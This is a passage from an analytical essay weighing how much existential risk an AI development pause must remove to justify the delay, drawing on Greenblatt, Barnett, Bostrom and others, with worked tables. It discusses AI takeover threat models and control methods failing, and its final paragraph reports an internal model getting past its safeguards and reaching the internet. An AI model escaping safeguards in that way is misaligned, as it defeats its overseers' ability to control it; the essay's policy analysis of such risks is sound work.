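Barnett supports his rate with evidence from how people spend their money and time. Societies spend far more on health care and medical research than on preventing existential catastrophes, and politicians give them little attention. If people cared much about the distant future, he argues, governments would carry less debt and households would save more. If they cared about humanity apart from the people in it, birth rates would probably not have fallen so sharply around the world.

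Greenblatt objected that the same method would show that people hardly care about dying of old age. Research aimed explicitly at ageing gets even less money than preventing catastrophes, and many people ignore simple steps that would lengthen their lives. He thinks people mostly want their children, and at least several generations after them, to grow up and live full lives. He therefore started from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halved it to allow for people's special concern for children, which gives about 0.1%.

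Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine fights ageing under other names. Anti-smoking campaigns reduce the damage that builds up in people's lungs, and societies also spend heavily on reducing air pollution and obesity. He predicted that people would pay high prices for a treatment that clearly slowed ageing and would want governments to subsidise it. Greenblatt largely accepted this, but still guessed people would say the death of a child or young adult matters five to ten times as much as losing extra years of life up to age 130.

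That guess explains much of the gap between their rates. If every death during a delay counted a fifth to a tenth as much as a young person's, the rate would fall from 0.76 to between 0.08 and 0.15 points. But some of the people who die each year are young, and if they made up a quarter of the deaths and counted in full, the rate would be between 0.25 and 0.3 points. Greenblatt and Barnett can therefore reach different rates by weighting deaths in old age differently, even if they agree about the distant future.

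Health budgets are weak evidence for either rate. People may spend little on preventing extinction because they think it unlikely or because no single country can prevent it, and neither reason shows how bad they think it would be. Greenblatt himself distrusts the method, pointing out that governments also spend heavily on staying in power, so the same reasoning would imply that societies care a lot about not losing control to AI.

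Barnett also proposed a thought experiment. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and then a painful death, and new humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first, although humanity goes extinct. He's probably right, but that choice rules out only an extreme concern for the species. In the second scenario, every living person loses a century of happiness and is tortured too, so someone could choose the first and still think that extinction is many times worse than the deaths alone.

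Greenblatt thinks that, by common sense, the total risk matters as well as the yearly reduction in risk. He thinks ordinary people would never build powerful AI if it would kill 70% of people in expectation and waiting did nothing to change that. He guesses they would start refusing somewhere between 5% and 20%. In Bostrom's model, a now-or-never launch is worthwhile at any risk below 97%. Someone who shares the common-sense limit could not express it as an exchange rate, because they would refuse a 30% risk no matter how much risk reduction they required for each year of delay.

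### Does a rate of 1% a year lead to extinction?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different objection in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 post by Nate Soares. Suppose people slow AI only if each year of slowing removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. Habryka argued that following this rule consistently would more likely than not cause human extinction within 100 years, because people would keep accepting a 1% chance of extinction each year in exchange for faster AI.

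His arithmetic is right if the gamble recurs every year. The chance of surviving a 1% risk 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of extinction is 63%. It passes one half after 69 years. If the annual risk is instead 0.76%, the death rate, the chance of extinction over a century is still 53%, but at Greenblatt's 0.1% it is under 10%.

Another participant replied that people take this gamble only once. Someone who wants as many living people as possible to reach a very long life has no reason to keep taking such risks after superintelligence arrives, since few other choices would trade human control of the future for longer lives. On this account, the rule determines when to launch. If the transition risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone following the 1% rule would wait about 15 years, until the risk is about 10% and another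 year would remove only one percentage point. That 10% chance of extinction is far below Habryka's 63%. His figure would be more accurate if each new generation of AI brought its own danger, because people would then face the same choice many times.

A single gamble can still be very dangerous if research is slow. Suppose the risk starts at 60% and falls by 0.9 points a year. Under the 1% rule, we would launch immediately and accept a 60% chance of extinction. But at that risk, the break-even reduction for someone who cares only about people alive now is about 0.3 points a year, so the rule is wrong even for them. If the death rate rises as the population ages, the best wait is about 20 years. The risk at launch would still be above 40%, so part of Habryka's worry remains.

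Habryka also argued that a person who ignores future people should accept a 50% chance of extinction if that spared the present population a delay of more than about 35 years. He based this on a table from ChatGPT in which half of the people now alive die within 30 years. That would require about 134 million deaths a year, more than twice the present number. With the rising death rate used above, half of them die in about 40 years. This correction makes delay look somewhat less harmful, but his point still holds, since as many of today's people would die during a 40-year wait for a perfectly safe launch as would be expected to die from an immediate launch with a 50% risk. Habryka does not recommend such a gamble. He considers it unreasonable to ignore future people and thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability well above 50%. His aim was to show how much the case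 for slowing down depends on counting future people.

One reader of the exchange had assumed that people who count only today's eight billion would also count anyone born in the next 20 years. Another distinguished three groups: people alive both now and at the time of a catastrophe, everyone alive at that time, and the children those people would have had. Counting everyone alive at the time is a natural compromise, and it keeps the risk reduction needed to justify each year of delay near 0.76 points, rather than rising as today's population ages.

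Even a rate of one point a year would justify more caution than governments now show. One participant thought it would justify delaying vastly superhuman AI for about ten years while using weaker AI systems under close control. The same participant put the chance that the world would respond on anything like that scale at about 7%. A rate of one point a year would not support the longest pauses, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that would last until developers could justify their confidence in safety, which might take decades of research. With a transition risk of 50%, a 30-year halt would have to remove about 17 points of risk to be worthwhile at a rate of one point a year, but only 1.5 points at a rate of 0.1 points a year.

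### How much the future counts

One way to choose a rate is to generalize Greenblatt's multiple of 350. Let *M* be how many times worse an existential catastrophe is than the deaths of everyone now alive. In a year of delay, 0.76% of those people die, so the break-even reduction in existential risk is 0.76/*M* percentage points, plus any background risk that superintelligence would have ended. The loss of distant galaxies is too small to affect the result.

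| What a catastrophe destroys | *M* | Points per year, deaths only | Points per year with Ord's background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 1 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Also nine times as many future people | 10 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Also about 2.9 trillion future people | 350 | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's figure for a long future on Earth | 1.2 million | 0.0000006 | 0.09 |

The rates in the third column differ by a factor of more than a million, but those in the last column differ by a factor of nine. Someone who accepts Ord's estimates therefore needs a rate of at least 0.09 no matter how much they value the future, and needs a much higher rate only if they give the future little weight. The choice of moral view matters far more to someone who thinks other existential risks are small.

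The table assumes that every life counts equally, whenever it occurs. Under pure time discounting at a yearly rate *δ*, later lives count less and the exchange rate is about equal to *δ*. A discount rate of 0.1% therefore gives about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay, however many galaxies there are to settle. The galaxies would matter more than the discounting only if *δ* were below about one part in 5 billion a year.

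The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* notes that, at a discount rate of 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of one person's welfare today. It also cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's observation that any positive rate "eventually wins". Anyone who adopts 1% because it gives a sensible exchange rate between delay and risk must also accept that the welfare of people in the distant future counts for almost nothing. Discounting for the chance of human extinction uses the same formula but doesn't imply that future people matter less, because it reflects only the doubt that they will ever exist. Including this background risk in *δ* when it is already in the calculation would count it twice.

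One could also assume that extra resources matter less and less as a civilisation grows, so that each doubling of the number of stars adds the same value. If each of the 17 billion reachable galaxies held as many stars as the Milky Way, which is generous, going from one star to all of them would take 72 doublings, and the Milky Way alone would provide 38 of these. Losing three galaxies a year would then remove only about a fiftieth as large a share of the total value as it would if value were proportional to the number of stars.

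The stake shrinks much more, because the whole reachable universe is now worth 72 doublings rather than some 10²¹ times as much as one star. Someone who thinks each doubling is worth as much as the lives of everyone now alive would set *M* at 73, which gives a rate of 0.01 points a year before accounting for background risk. If value levels off entirely once people on Earth are flourishing, *M* is smaller and the rate higher. Greenblatt has asked whether a person with everyday values cares at all about what happens outside the solar system. For anyone who doesn't, distant galaxies add nothing to either side of the comparison.

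### Refusing to bet on tiny probabilities

Some people accept that the future could be enormous but refuse to let very small chances of affecting it decide what they do. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives two reasons to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a vast reward. People reason badly about chances of one in a sextillion, and people who act on such chances would also have to consider every other bizarre possibility, such as making a stranger late home from work and so changing which child he conceives.

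This refusal matters most at the lowest exchange rates. If galaxies were the only loss, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it had a one in 550 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. A person who ignores all chances below one in a million would treat that chance as zero and count only the roughly 8% of living people who would die during the pause. At Greenblatt's rate of 0.002, the same pause needs a one in 5,000 chance, well above such a cut-off. Greenblatt has argued that people don't normally think it foolish to enter a lottery with a one in 20,000 chance of winning if the expected return is positive. They also vote, fight in wars, and campaign for policies that might slightly reduce the chance of nuclear war.

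Cut-offs also produce odd results when people divide up a pause. With a cut-off of one in a million, a ten-year pause that lowers existential risk by five in a million passes and counts at full value. But ten decisions to pause for another year, each lowering the risk by 0.5 in a million, all fail. A person using a cut-off should therefore judge a pause as a whole, although nobody can commit future governments to finishing it.

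The size of the total risk doesn't settle the matter either, because the relevant probability is the chance that this particular pause prevents a disaster, which could be very small even if the total risk is large. Soares thinks that people do damage when they argue for action on AI by saying that even a very small chance of disaster would be worth preventing, because hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the total risk is that small. Commenters beneath his post named sceptics who put the total risk at about 1%, which still isn't tiny.

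### Weighing several moral views at once

Many people are unsure which of these views is right. They could give each view a credence, or degree of belief, and use the credences as weights to average the value of each option across the views. This requires a common unit of value, which the views themselves don't provide.

Suppose someone gives 99% credence to the person-affecting view and 1% to the impersonal view, and values a life saved equally on both. If a long future on Earth holds 10¹⁶ lives, the average value of *M* is about 12,000, and the exchange rate falls from 0.76 to 0.00006 points a year. The impersonal view determines the result despite its 1% credence because it counts more lives.

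They could instead rescale the views so that each has equal influence, by making either an existential catastrophe or a year of delay equally bad on both. Neither scale is obviously right, and they give very different rates. For someone who divides their credence evenly between the two views and ignores background risk, the first scale gives 0.38 points a year, the average of 0.76 and almost zero. The second makes a catastrophe vastly worse on the impersonal view than on the other, and gives a rate of about 0.00000004 points a year.

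Background risk makes this problem much less serious, because it raises the rate on every view. Consider a person who gives 60% credence to the impersonal view without discounting, 30% to the person-affecting view and 10% to an impersonal view with 1% discounting. They accept Ord's background risk of 0.09 points a year. If a catastrophe is equally bad on all three views, their rate is

0.09 + (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.76) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.42 points per year.

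If a year of delay is equally bad on all three views, the rate is 0.15. Assuming a transition risk of 20% and today's death rate throughout, a ten-year pause must remove 3.4 percentage points of risk at the higher rate and 1.2 at the lower one. Both reductions are demanding but possible, and someone who expected the pause to remove five points could support it without deciding how to compare the views.

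Barnett starts from a similar mixture of values but reaches the opposite verdict. He gives substantial weight both to people alive now and to the long-term welfare of all conscious beings. He thinks faster AI clearly benefits the first group, while the impartial case for delay is weak and uncertain, so he sides against delay. His post, *The standard case for delaying AI*, describes the usual argument that delay reduces the risk of human extinction or disempowerment so much that the harm to living people is negligible. He rejects this argument because an AI civilisation could have value too. He also puts the chance that all intelligent life goes extinct this century at only around 1%.

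For this to work, Barnett needs the expected loss from an AI takeover to be very close to zero. If a takeover would on average destroy even 1% of a future of 10¹⁶ lives, *M* would be about 12,000, and averaging in lives would give a rate far below anything he defends. He can avoid this result if he thinks AIs could as easily do better than humans as worse, so that the two possibilities cancel, or if he rescales the views to limit the influence of the larger one. Anyone who finds neither step convincing should give more weight to delay than he does.

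Bostrom mentions a different approach to moral uncertainty, the moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it and the delegates bargain over what to do. They don't need a common unit, because they can trade concessions on the questions that matter least to them. Delegates for the impersonal view care a lot about existential risk and very little about a few years' delay, while those for people now alive care about the deaths that delay would cause. They might agree on a pause along with much more spending on medicine.

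In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter made a proposal of this kind. The commenter said that the AI industry spends around $200 billion a year on research, while longevity research gets less than $10 billion, and suggested moving the money to longevity, which would carry virtually no risk of extinction. Habryka doubted that this would work as well as AI, because humanity is not very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Another participant suggested using controlled AI systems to reduce deaths during the delay. If such measures halved the death rate, the person with the mixed views above would need a pause to remove 0.31 points of risk a year instead of 0.42. The parliament does not produce a single number, because the bargain depends on how the delegates vote and what happens if they fail to agree.

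## Estimating how much risk a pause removes

Once someone has chosen an exchange rate, they also need to estimate Δ*p*, the amount by which a pause lowers existential risk. Nobody can observe Δ*p*, because it compares a world with a pause to a world without one, and only one of them will exist. It can also be negative, since a badly run pause could leave humanity in more danger than no pause. Estimating it means asking what people would do with the extra time, what everyone else would do in the meantime, and how likely the pause is to end.

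### What people could do with more time

Those who expect a large Δ*p* mostly fear that the last stage of AI development will go very fast. In an exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt described how vastly superhuman AIs might arrive less than a year after AIs that can do all AI research, and possibly less than four months after. Developers would then have only a few months to observe AIs before handing safety research over to them, including tasks whose results humans can't check.

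By default, he expects about 7% of the effort in those months to go into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A two-year delay with about 70% of the effort on alignment would mean ten times the effort for ten times as long, which is a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. He thinks this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by around a half, or maybe a third. To halve the risk, each doubling has to remove about 10% of the remaining risk. If each doubling removed only 3%, the whole increase would cut the risk by less than a fifth.

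Barnett doubts that a pause would produce much useful safety research, because he thinks researchers learn from building the technology and seeing people use it, which a pause would interrupt. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and is very sceptical that a one-year pause would lower it much. Greenblatt's pause would stop only the growth of general capability, so companies could keep finding uses for existing systems and making them cheaper. He also points out that a very fast AI transition would interrupt this learning too.

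He would slow development only as much as necessary to leave at least two and a half years between the full automation of AI research and vastly superhuman AI. If the gap would be longer than that anyway, he would not slow development at all. Much of his disagreement with Barnett is therefore about how long the gap would be without a slowdown. Measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research could partly settle that before anyone has to decide whether to slow down.

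More time would also allow more testing. Bostrom models developers who have a complete system but don't know how dangerous it is. The chance that it causes a catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, for an average of 50%. Whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If they tested it at the outset, a pass would lower their estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a fail would raise it to about 80%. Testing lets them launch a system that passes and keep working on one that fails, though the test itself doesn't make the system safer. Bostrom notes that such tests could hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and that they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

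Finally, a pause would give governments and the public longer to respond. Greenblatt thinks a fast transition would probably concentrate power in very few hands and make AI-assisted coups more likely, because nobody else would have time to notice and react. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, so a lower chance of one counts towards Δ*p*. Barnett, by contrast, fears that the centralised authority needed to enforce a pause would make the world much less free, even if it slightly reduced existential risk.

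### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but doesn't estimate their probabilities. For example, research could move underground, or to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. A moratorium that exempted national security would shift work from civilian companies to the military, where there would be more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Under an international agreement, some states might cheat, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict.

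The effect of such a shift depends on how likely it is and how much more dangerous the other developers are. Suppose the transition risk is 20%, and a five-year pause would halve it if everyone complied. If there is a 15% chance that someone ignores the pause and launches first, with a 40% risk, the total is

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 40% = 14.5%.

The pause then removes 5.5 percentage points of risk instead of 10. If the chance of such a launch is one in three, the pause does not change the risk, and if the chance is higher, the pause raises it.

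Opinions differ on how high that chance is. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a common argument that slowing AI would hold back the United States more than other countries, and that public criticism would discourage the most careful companies first. She is unconvinced that technology is so hard to restrain. For instance, countries have barely pursued cloning or genetically modifying people, although both could make a country more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. This comparison supports her view only modestly, because AI brings commercial and military gains much sooner than cloning would.

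Enforcement could also leave little to gain from cheating. In *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, describing the plan, say that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that inspectors can see. One critic says the plan's designers seem to largely discount the possibility that a small laboratory will discover a method that needs little computing power. The critic mostly agrees with them, estimating that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, but thinks that much depends on this question. If the estimate is right, controlling chips would make such a discovery unlikely but not impossible.

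A second danger is the jump in capability when a pause ends, if chips and algorithms have kept improving. Such a jump would shorten the period that Greenblatt wants to lengthen. If a two-year halt cut the time between automated AI research and vastly superhuman AI from a year to four months, researchers would lose two thirds of their time to study the most relevant systems. Society would also have had less practice living with weaker AI. In the most extreme case on Bostrom's list, the halt lasts until people can run a superintelligence on home computers, where no government could control it.

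Other failures are political. Badly designed rules could replace real safety work with paperwork. If campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. The campaign could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so speed up the race between states, or provoke AI companies into sidelining their safety researchers. It could also radicalise some supporters and polarise opinion until careful legislation becomes impossible. A pause that caused a recession might make people see politics as zero-sum, and the institutions that enforced it might push governments towards totalitarianism.

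Some of these harms can happen even without a pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project's researchers put the chance of their plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. If a pause would remove ten percentage points of risk and a campaign gave it a 10% chance of happening, the campaign would remove one point in expectation, and side effects that added one point would cancel that benefit. However, Bostrom grants that a failed campaign might increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative to a pause.

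One item on his list, longer exposure to other dangers such as engineered pandemics, is already part of the delay cost *L*. Subtracting it from Δ*p* as well would count it twice.

How serious the rest are depends on who imposes the pause:

| Route | How it ends | Dangers Bostrom associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer gives up some of its lead | A competitor catches up, unless it also agrees to wait | Few, but current leads last only months |
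| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Bureaucracy, militarisation, coups from within the state, staying in force too long |
| States agree on a prohibition | The states lift it, or it collapses | With strict enforcement, a permanent ban or global totalitarianism; with loose enforcement, covert programmes and development by the least cooperative states |

The safest route offers the shortest pause, and the route that could allow a pause long enough for years of research has the most ways to go wrong. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China are in a close race, both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

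### The chance that a pause never ends

The last item on Bostrom's list is the short moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. Let *q* be the probability of this, and let *p*′ be the transition risk at the end of a pause that does end. The expected value of the future with the pause is then

(1 − *q*) · (1 − *p*′) · (1 − *L*).

The possibility of a ban therefore reduces the expected value of a pause by about *q* · (1 − *p*′), which is slightly less than *q* when the remaining risk is low. This term doesn't include the pause's intended length, so a six-month pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent loses about as much from that chance as a five-year pause with the same 2% chance, but it produces less safety progress to offset that loss.

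Suppose the transition risk is 20%, and that a six-month pause would lower it to 18% and a five-year pause to 10%. The table shows the net reduction in percentage points, before subtracting anything for the delay.

| Intended length | No chance of a permanent ban | 1% chance | 2% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| Five years | 10.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

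The short pause becomes harmful once its chance of causing a permanent ban passes 2.4%, and the long one at about 11%. That chance would differ between the two pauses. A developer that gives up its own lead can hardly cause a permanent ban, while a strictly enforced global treaty would leave nowhere for development to continue.

For someone who thinks the only loss from delay is distant galaxies, the chance of a permanent ban, *q*, matters far more than the length of the pause. A one-in-a-million chance of a ban is as bad as about 5,500 years of delay. *q* also matters a lot to someone who counts only people now alive, because on Bostrom's assumptions a ban would destroy 97% as much as a catastrophe would. But if those people discount their own future at 3% a year, the loss is only 44% as large.

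A ban might last for a century and then end, and people would disagree much more about that outcome than about a ban that never ends. Suppose that a five-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 100 years, and that the transition risk afterwards is 10%. With Ord's background risk, a century of waiting loses 9% of the future, so this possibility lowers the expected value of the future by about 0.4 percentage points. For someone who counts only people now alive, the loss is over four points, because nearly all of them would die before the ban ended. Calling both kinds of ban "permanent" hides this difference. With background risk at that level, a ban that never ended would leave humanity about 1,000 years on average before some other catastrophe.

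Bostrom describes how a launch could be postponed endlessly because people treat immediate harms as far worse than distant ones. A swimmer may resolve to go in and then balk at the cold water, although only the timing has changed. A government could likewise choose a launch date, decide on the day that it isn't ready, and repeat this at every new date. He thinks a ban is more likely to last if a mass movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials imposed it for practical reasons.

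Past restrictions have differed in how readily they were relaxed. Grace mentions that early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium, then replaced it with guidelines that banned only certain experiments. She also notes that American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. She uses these cases to show that societies can restrain valuable technologies, but the strep A ban also shows that a restriction can outlast its usefulness by decades. Two cases are too few to estimate *q*, but they make it hard to defend a value close to zero for a government ban.

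A planned end date might lower *q*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the *AI 2040* researchers say people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready. That aim is very different from a permanent ban, but it doesn't bind the governments that would have to end the restrictions.

Together, these deductions shrink the benefit of the five-year pause in the earlier example from 10 points to 3.8. After allowing for a less careful developer, the pause lowered the risk from 20% to 14.5%. Adding a 2% chance of a permanent ban makes the probability of a good outcome 0.98 × 85.5%, or 83.8%, compared with 80% without a pause. The remaining 3.8-point reduction is nine or ten times what is needed to justify a five-year pause at Ord's background risk, but only slightly more than the three points or so that someone counting only living people would require.

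### Why the timing matters

A year of pause can remove much more risk at one stage of development than at another. In Bostrom's account, safety researchers make moderate progress before a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because they must work on weaker systems and can't know which methods the final one will use. Once it exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. Progress is then very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to the earlier rate for several years, as the easiest problems run out, and finally becomes very slow.

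Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists. The rates of progress below are illustrative, not Bostrom's figures.

| Stage | Share of remaining risk that research removes | Percentage points removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 5% a year | 1.0 |
| First three months with the system | 30% in total | 24 |
| The following year | 30% | 4.2 |
| The next five years | 5% a year | 0.5, falling to 0.4 |
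| After that | 1% a year | under 0.08 |

Fifteen months of work on the finished system would cut the risk from 20% to 9.8%. The same 15 months of work before the system existed would cut it by only about 1.2 points. At this level of risk, someone who counts only people now alive needs each year of delay to remove about 0.6 points, so they should launch after the 15 months. Someone who needs only enough reduction to offset Ord's background risk should wait another five years, until research removes less than 0.09 points a year.

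An early pause is worth even less if a late one will follow. A year of waiting before the system exists lowers the risk from 20% to 19%, but the later pause would have removed about half of that point anyway. The remaining half point is less than the 0.6 points needed on the person-affecting view, which explains why speeding up before a capable system exists is often the best choice in Bostrom's model. He sums up this strategy of hurrying first and pausing late as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system would arrive in five years by default, but the best launch date for one level of risk is only 1.3 years away.

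The advice to hurry at first comes from his person-affecting assumptions. On the impersonal view with Ord's background risk, a year's delay that removes half a percentage point of risk removes over five times what is needed to justify it, so slowing down early is worthwhile too. The advice to pause late holds on both views, because political support for pausing is limited and a pause removes more risk at that stage.

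An early pause could also use up that support. Bostrom's first item is a pause that comes too soon, after which people decide it was pointless and refuse another. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a 15-month late pause if nobody pauses early. Pausing for 15 months now would lower the risk slightly, but if it reduced the chance of the late pause to about 40%, the total risk would be unchanged. If the chance fell further, the early pause would increase the total risk.

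Waiting for the right moment to pause is risky, because developers can't be sure of stopping in time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers pausing only once AIs are capable enough to take over safety work. If the methods for controlling AIs fail before then, this plan probably involves a substantial risk of takeover along the way. The alternative is to stop at the last level where developers can still control their systems. If one company has a limited lead, the roadmap favours accepting some of this early risk to leave more time to make the handover safe. The case for stopping earlier is stronger if the lead is large or the control methods are weak.

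The fast progress that Bostrom expects also relies on AIs doing much of the safety research. If AIs speed up safety and capability work equally, halting capability work lets safety work get ahead. But the AIs doing the research might be unsafe, and Greenblatt's concern about tasks that humans can't check applies here too. Neither Greenblatt nor Bostrom bases the expected gain on a measured rate of automated safety research. If such research were no faster than human work, the table's second and third stages would be more like its first, and a late pause would lose much of its advantage.

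### Published estimates

A few people have put numbers on the effect of delay:

| Source | Delay | Effect on risk | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | Each year of alignment research | One point, from 50% | 1 |
| Greenblatt | Two years, if the transition would be fast | A third to a half of the takeover risk | 5 to 7.5, from 30% |
| Greenblatt | Five years, well timed | Half | 3, from 30% |
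| Barnett | Long and well timed | A tiny amount at most | Close to 0 |

All four are judgements. Greenblatt says a factor of two for the five-year slowdown "feels about right" and that he would be sympathetic to a higher factor. His 30% is an overall estimate of takeover risk if AI transforms the world. His two-year pause would happen only if the transition were fast and alignment unsolved. The risk is probably higher than 30% in those cases, so the table may understate how much risk the pause would remove.

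The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average and have a one-in-four chance of causing extinction. Someone who counted only extinction would credit his pause with removing a quarter as much risk. Even so, he calculates that a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it removes about a fortieth of the takeover risk. By that calculation, his two-year pause would remove seven to ten times as much risk as it needs to.

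McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives the most explicit reasoning for a yearly rate of risk reduction. He expects progress on alignment to slow as researchers solve the easy problems, but to speed up as more people join the field and as AI systems come to resemble the first superintelligence. He guesses that these effects combine into a roughly steady decline in risk. He presents his estimate of one percentage point a year as equivalent to saying that the alignment problem takes 50 years to solve, so neither figure is independent evidence for the other. He wrote in 2022, before most of the systems that safety researchers now study existed.

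Greenblatt (2025) later extended his estimates to different amounts of time and support in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He puts the risk of takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation gives safety work about ten years, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. In the intermediate cases, safety work gets one to three years secured by the American government, two to nine months from a leading company's own lead, or a small team with little support from its company.

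The 68-point gap can't all be attributed to ten years' delay, because the cooperative case also has far more money, more careful developers and less competition. But even if time accounted for only a tenth of the gap, a ten-year pause would remove nearly seven points of risk. At a starting risk of 75%, someone who counts only people now alive would need a reduction of about two points to justify the pause.

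Rodriguez and Cox report that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind *AI 2040*, still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments carry out the plan. This is twice Greenblatt's figure for a similar ten-year delay, although the two may not mean quite the same event. How much risk the plan removes also depends on how high Kokotajlo thinks the risk would be without it. If he thought it was 30%, the plan would remove 15 percentage points, and if he thought it was 70%, it would remove 55.

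Surveys of experts, by contrast, estimate *p* but not Δ*p*. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18% chance that human-level AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and another in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. An expert who answered 5% might think that a pause would remove all of that risk or none of it.

Delay could also change how good a successful future would be. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if advanced AI arrives on a medium timeline than on a short one, and 55–90% more than on a long one. It attributes the first difference mainly to a greater risk of extreme concentration of power when AI arrives soon, and the second to the growing influence of authoritarian governments when it arrives late.

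If a pause produced these differences, they would outweigh most of the risk reductions above. With a 10% transition risk, raising the value of a good future by 30% is worth more than removing the entire risk. A pause long enough to move the world from a medium to a late arrival would lose 35–47% of the value. But the estimates compare worlds where AI happens to arrive at different times, and a world that chose to wait might have better institutions than one where AI was hard to build. The estimates give a reason to avoid very long delays, but they are weak evidence for the size of the loss.

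We can measure how many people die each year, how far ahead the leading developer is and how often current systems fail particular tests. But converting a better test result into a lower probability of takeover requires judgement, so people have to decide how much to trust each estimate of Δ*p*.

Suppose the transition risk is 30%, and a five-year pause would either halve it, as Greenblatt thinks, or do nothing, as Barnett roughly thinks. Someone who accepts Ord's background risk and counts future lives fully should support the pause if they give Greenblatt's view more than about a 2% chance of being right. For someone who counts only people now alive, the threshold is 18%, assuming today's death rate. If the pause also has a 2% chance of becoming permanent, the thresholds rise to about 12% and 28%.

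## Testing actual pause proposals against the threshold

An exchange rate and an estimate of the transition risk are enough to work out how much risk a pause of a given length must remove. The table below shows this threshold in percentage points for five pause lengths at four exchange rates. At the assumed transition risk of 20%, no pause can meet a threshold above 20 percentage points.

| Length of pause | Lost galaxies only | Background risk of 0.1% a year | Today's death rate of 0.76% a year | Bostrom's 2026 model |
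|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| Six months | 7.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Two years | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Ten years | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 6.3 | 22 (impossible) |
| Fifty years | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 | 37 (impossible) | 192 (impossible) |

The background rate is Ord's total rounded up. Bostrom's model combines a 2.5% yearly death rate with 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

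In the two-year row, cosmic expansion loses 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future. Multiplying by the 80% chance of a good outcome gives a threshold of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ points. The threshold for background risk is 0.8 × (e^0.002 − 1), or 0.16 points, and for today's deaths it is 0.8 × (e^0.0152 − 1), or 1.2 points. In Bostrom's model, launching now gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. During a two-year pause, 4.9% of people die, and the average person lives through 1.95 of the two years. For the pause to break even, the survivors' lives after launch must add the other 1,118 years to the average. If the launch were certain to succeed, they would add 0.951 × 1,400 = 1,332 years, so the chance of success must be 1,118 / 1,332, or 84%. The risk must therefore fall from 20% to 16%.

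The first three columns scale with (1 − *p*) / 0.8, where *p* is the transition risk. At a risk of 50%, a two-year pause must remove 0.10 percentage points to make up for background risk and 0.77 to make up for deaths. Bostrom's model has to be calculated separately and gives 2.4 points. For someone who counts only living people and also accepts the background risk, the threshold is the sum of the two middle columns.

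### Pauses by one company

OpenAI paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Even if this had delayed AI worldwide by two weeks, the pause would have needed to remove only 0.074 points of existential risk in Bostrom's model. The true delay was probably much shorter, since one company's pause doesn't stop its rivals. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company said this pause hurt its competitive position. Neither pause came with an estimate of how much existential risk it removed.

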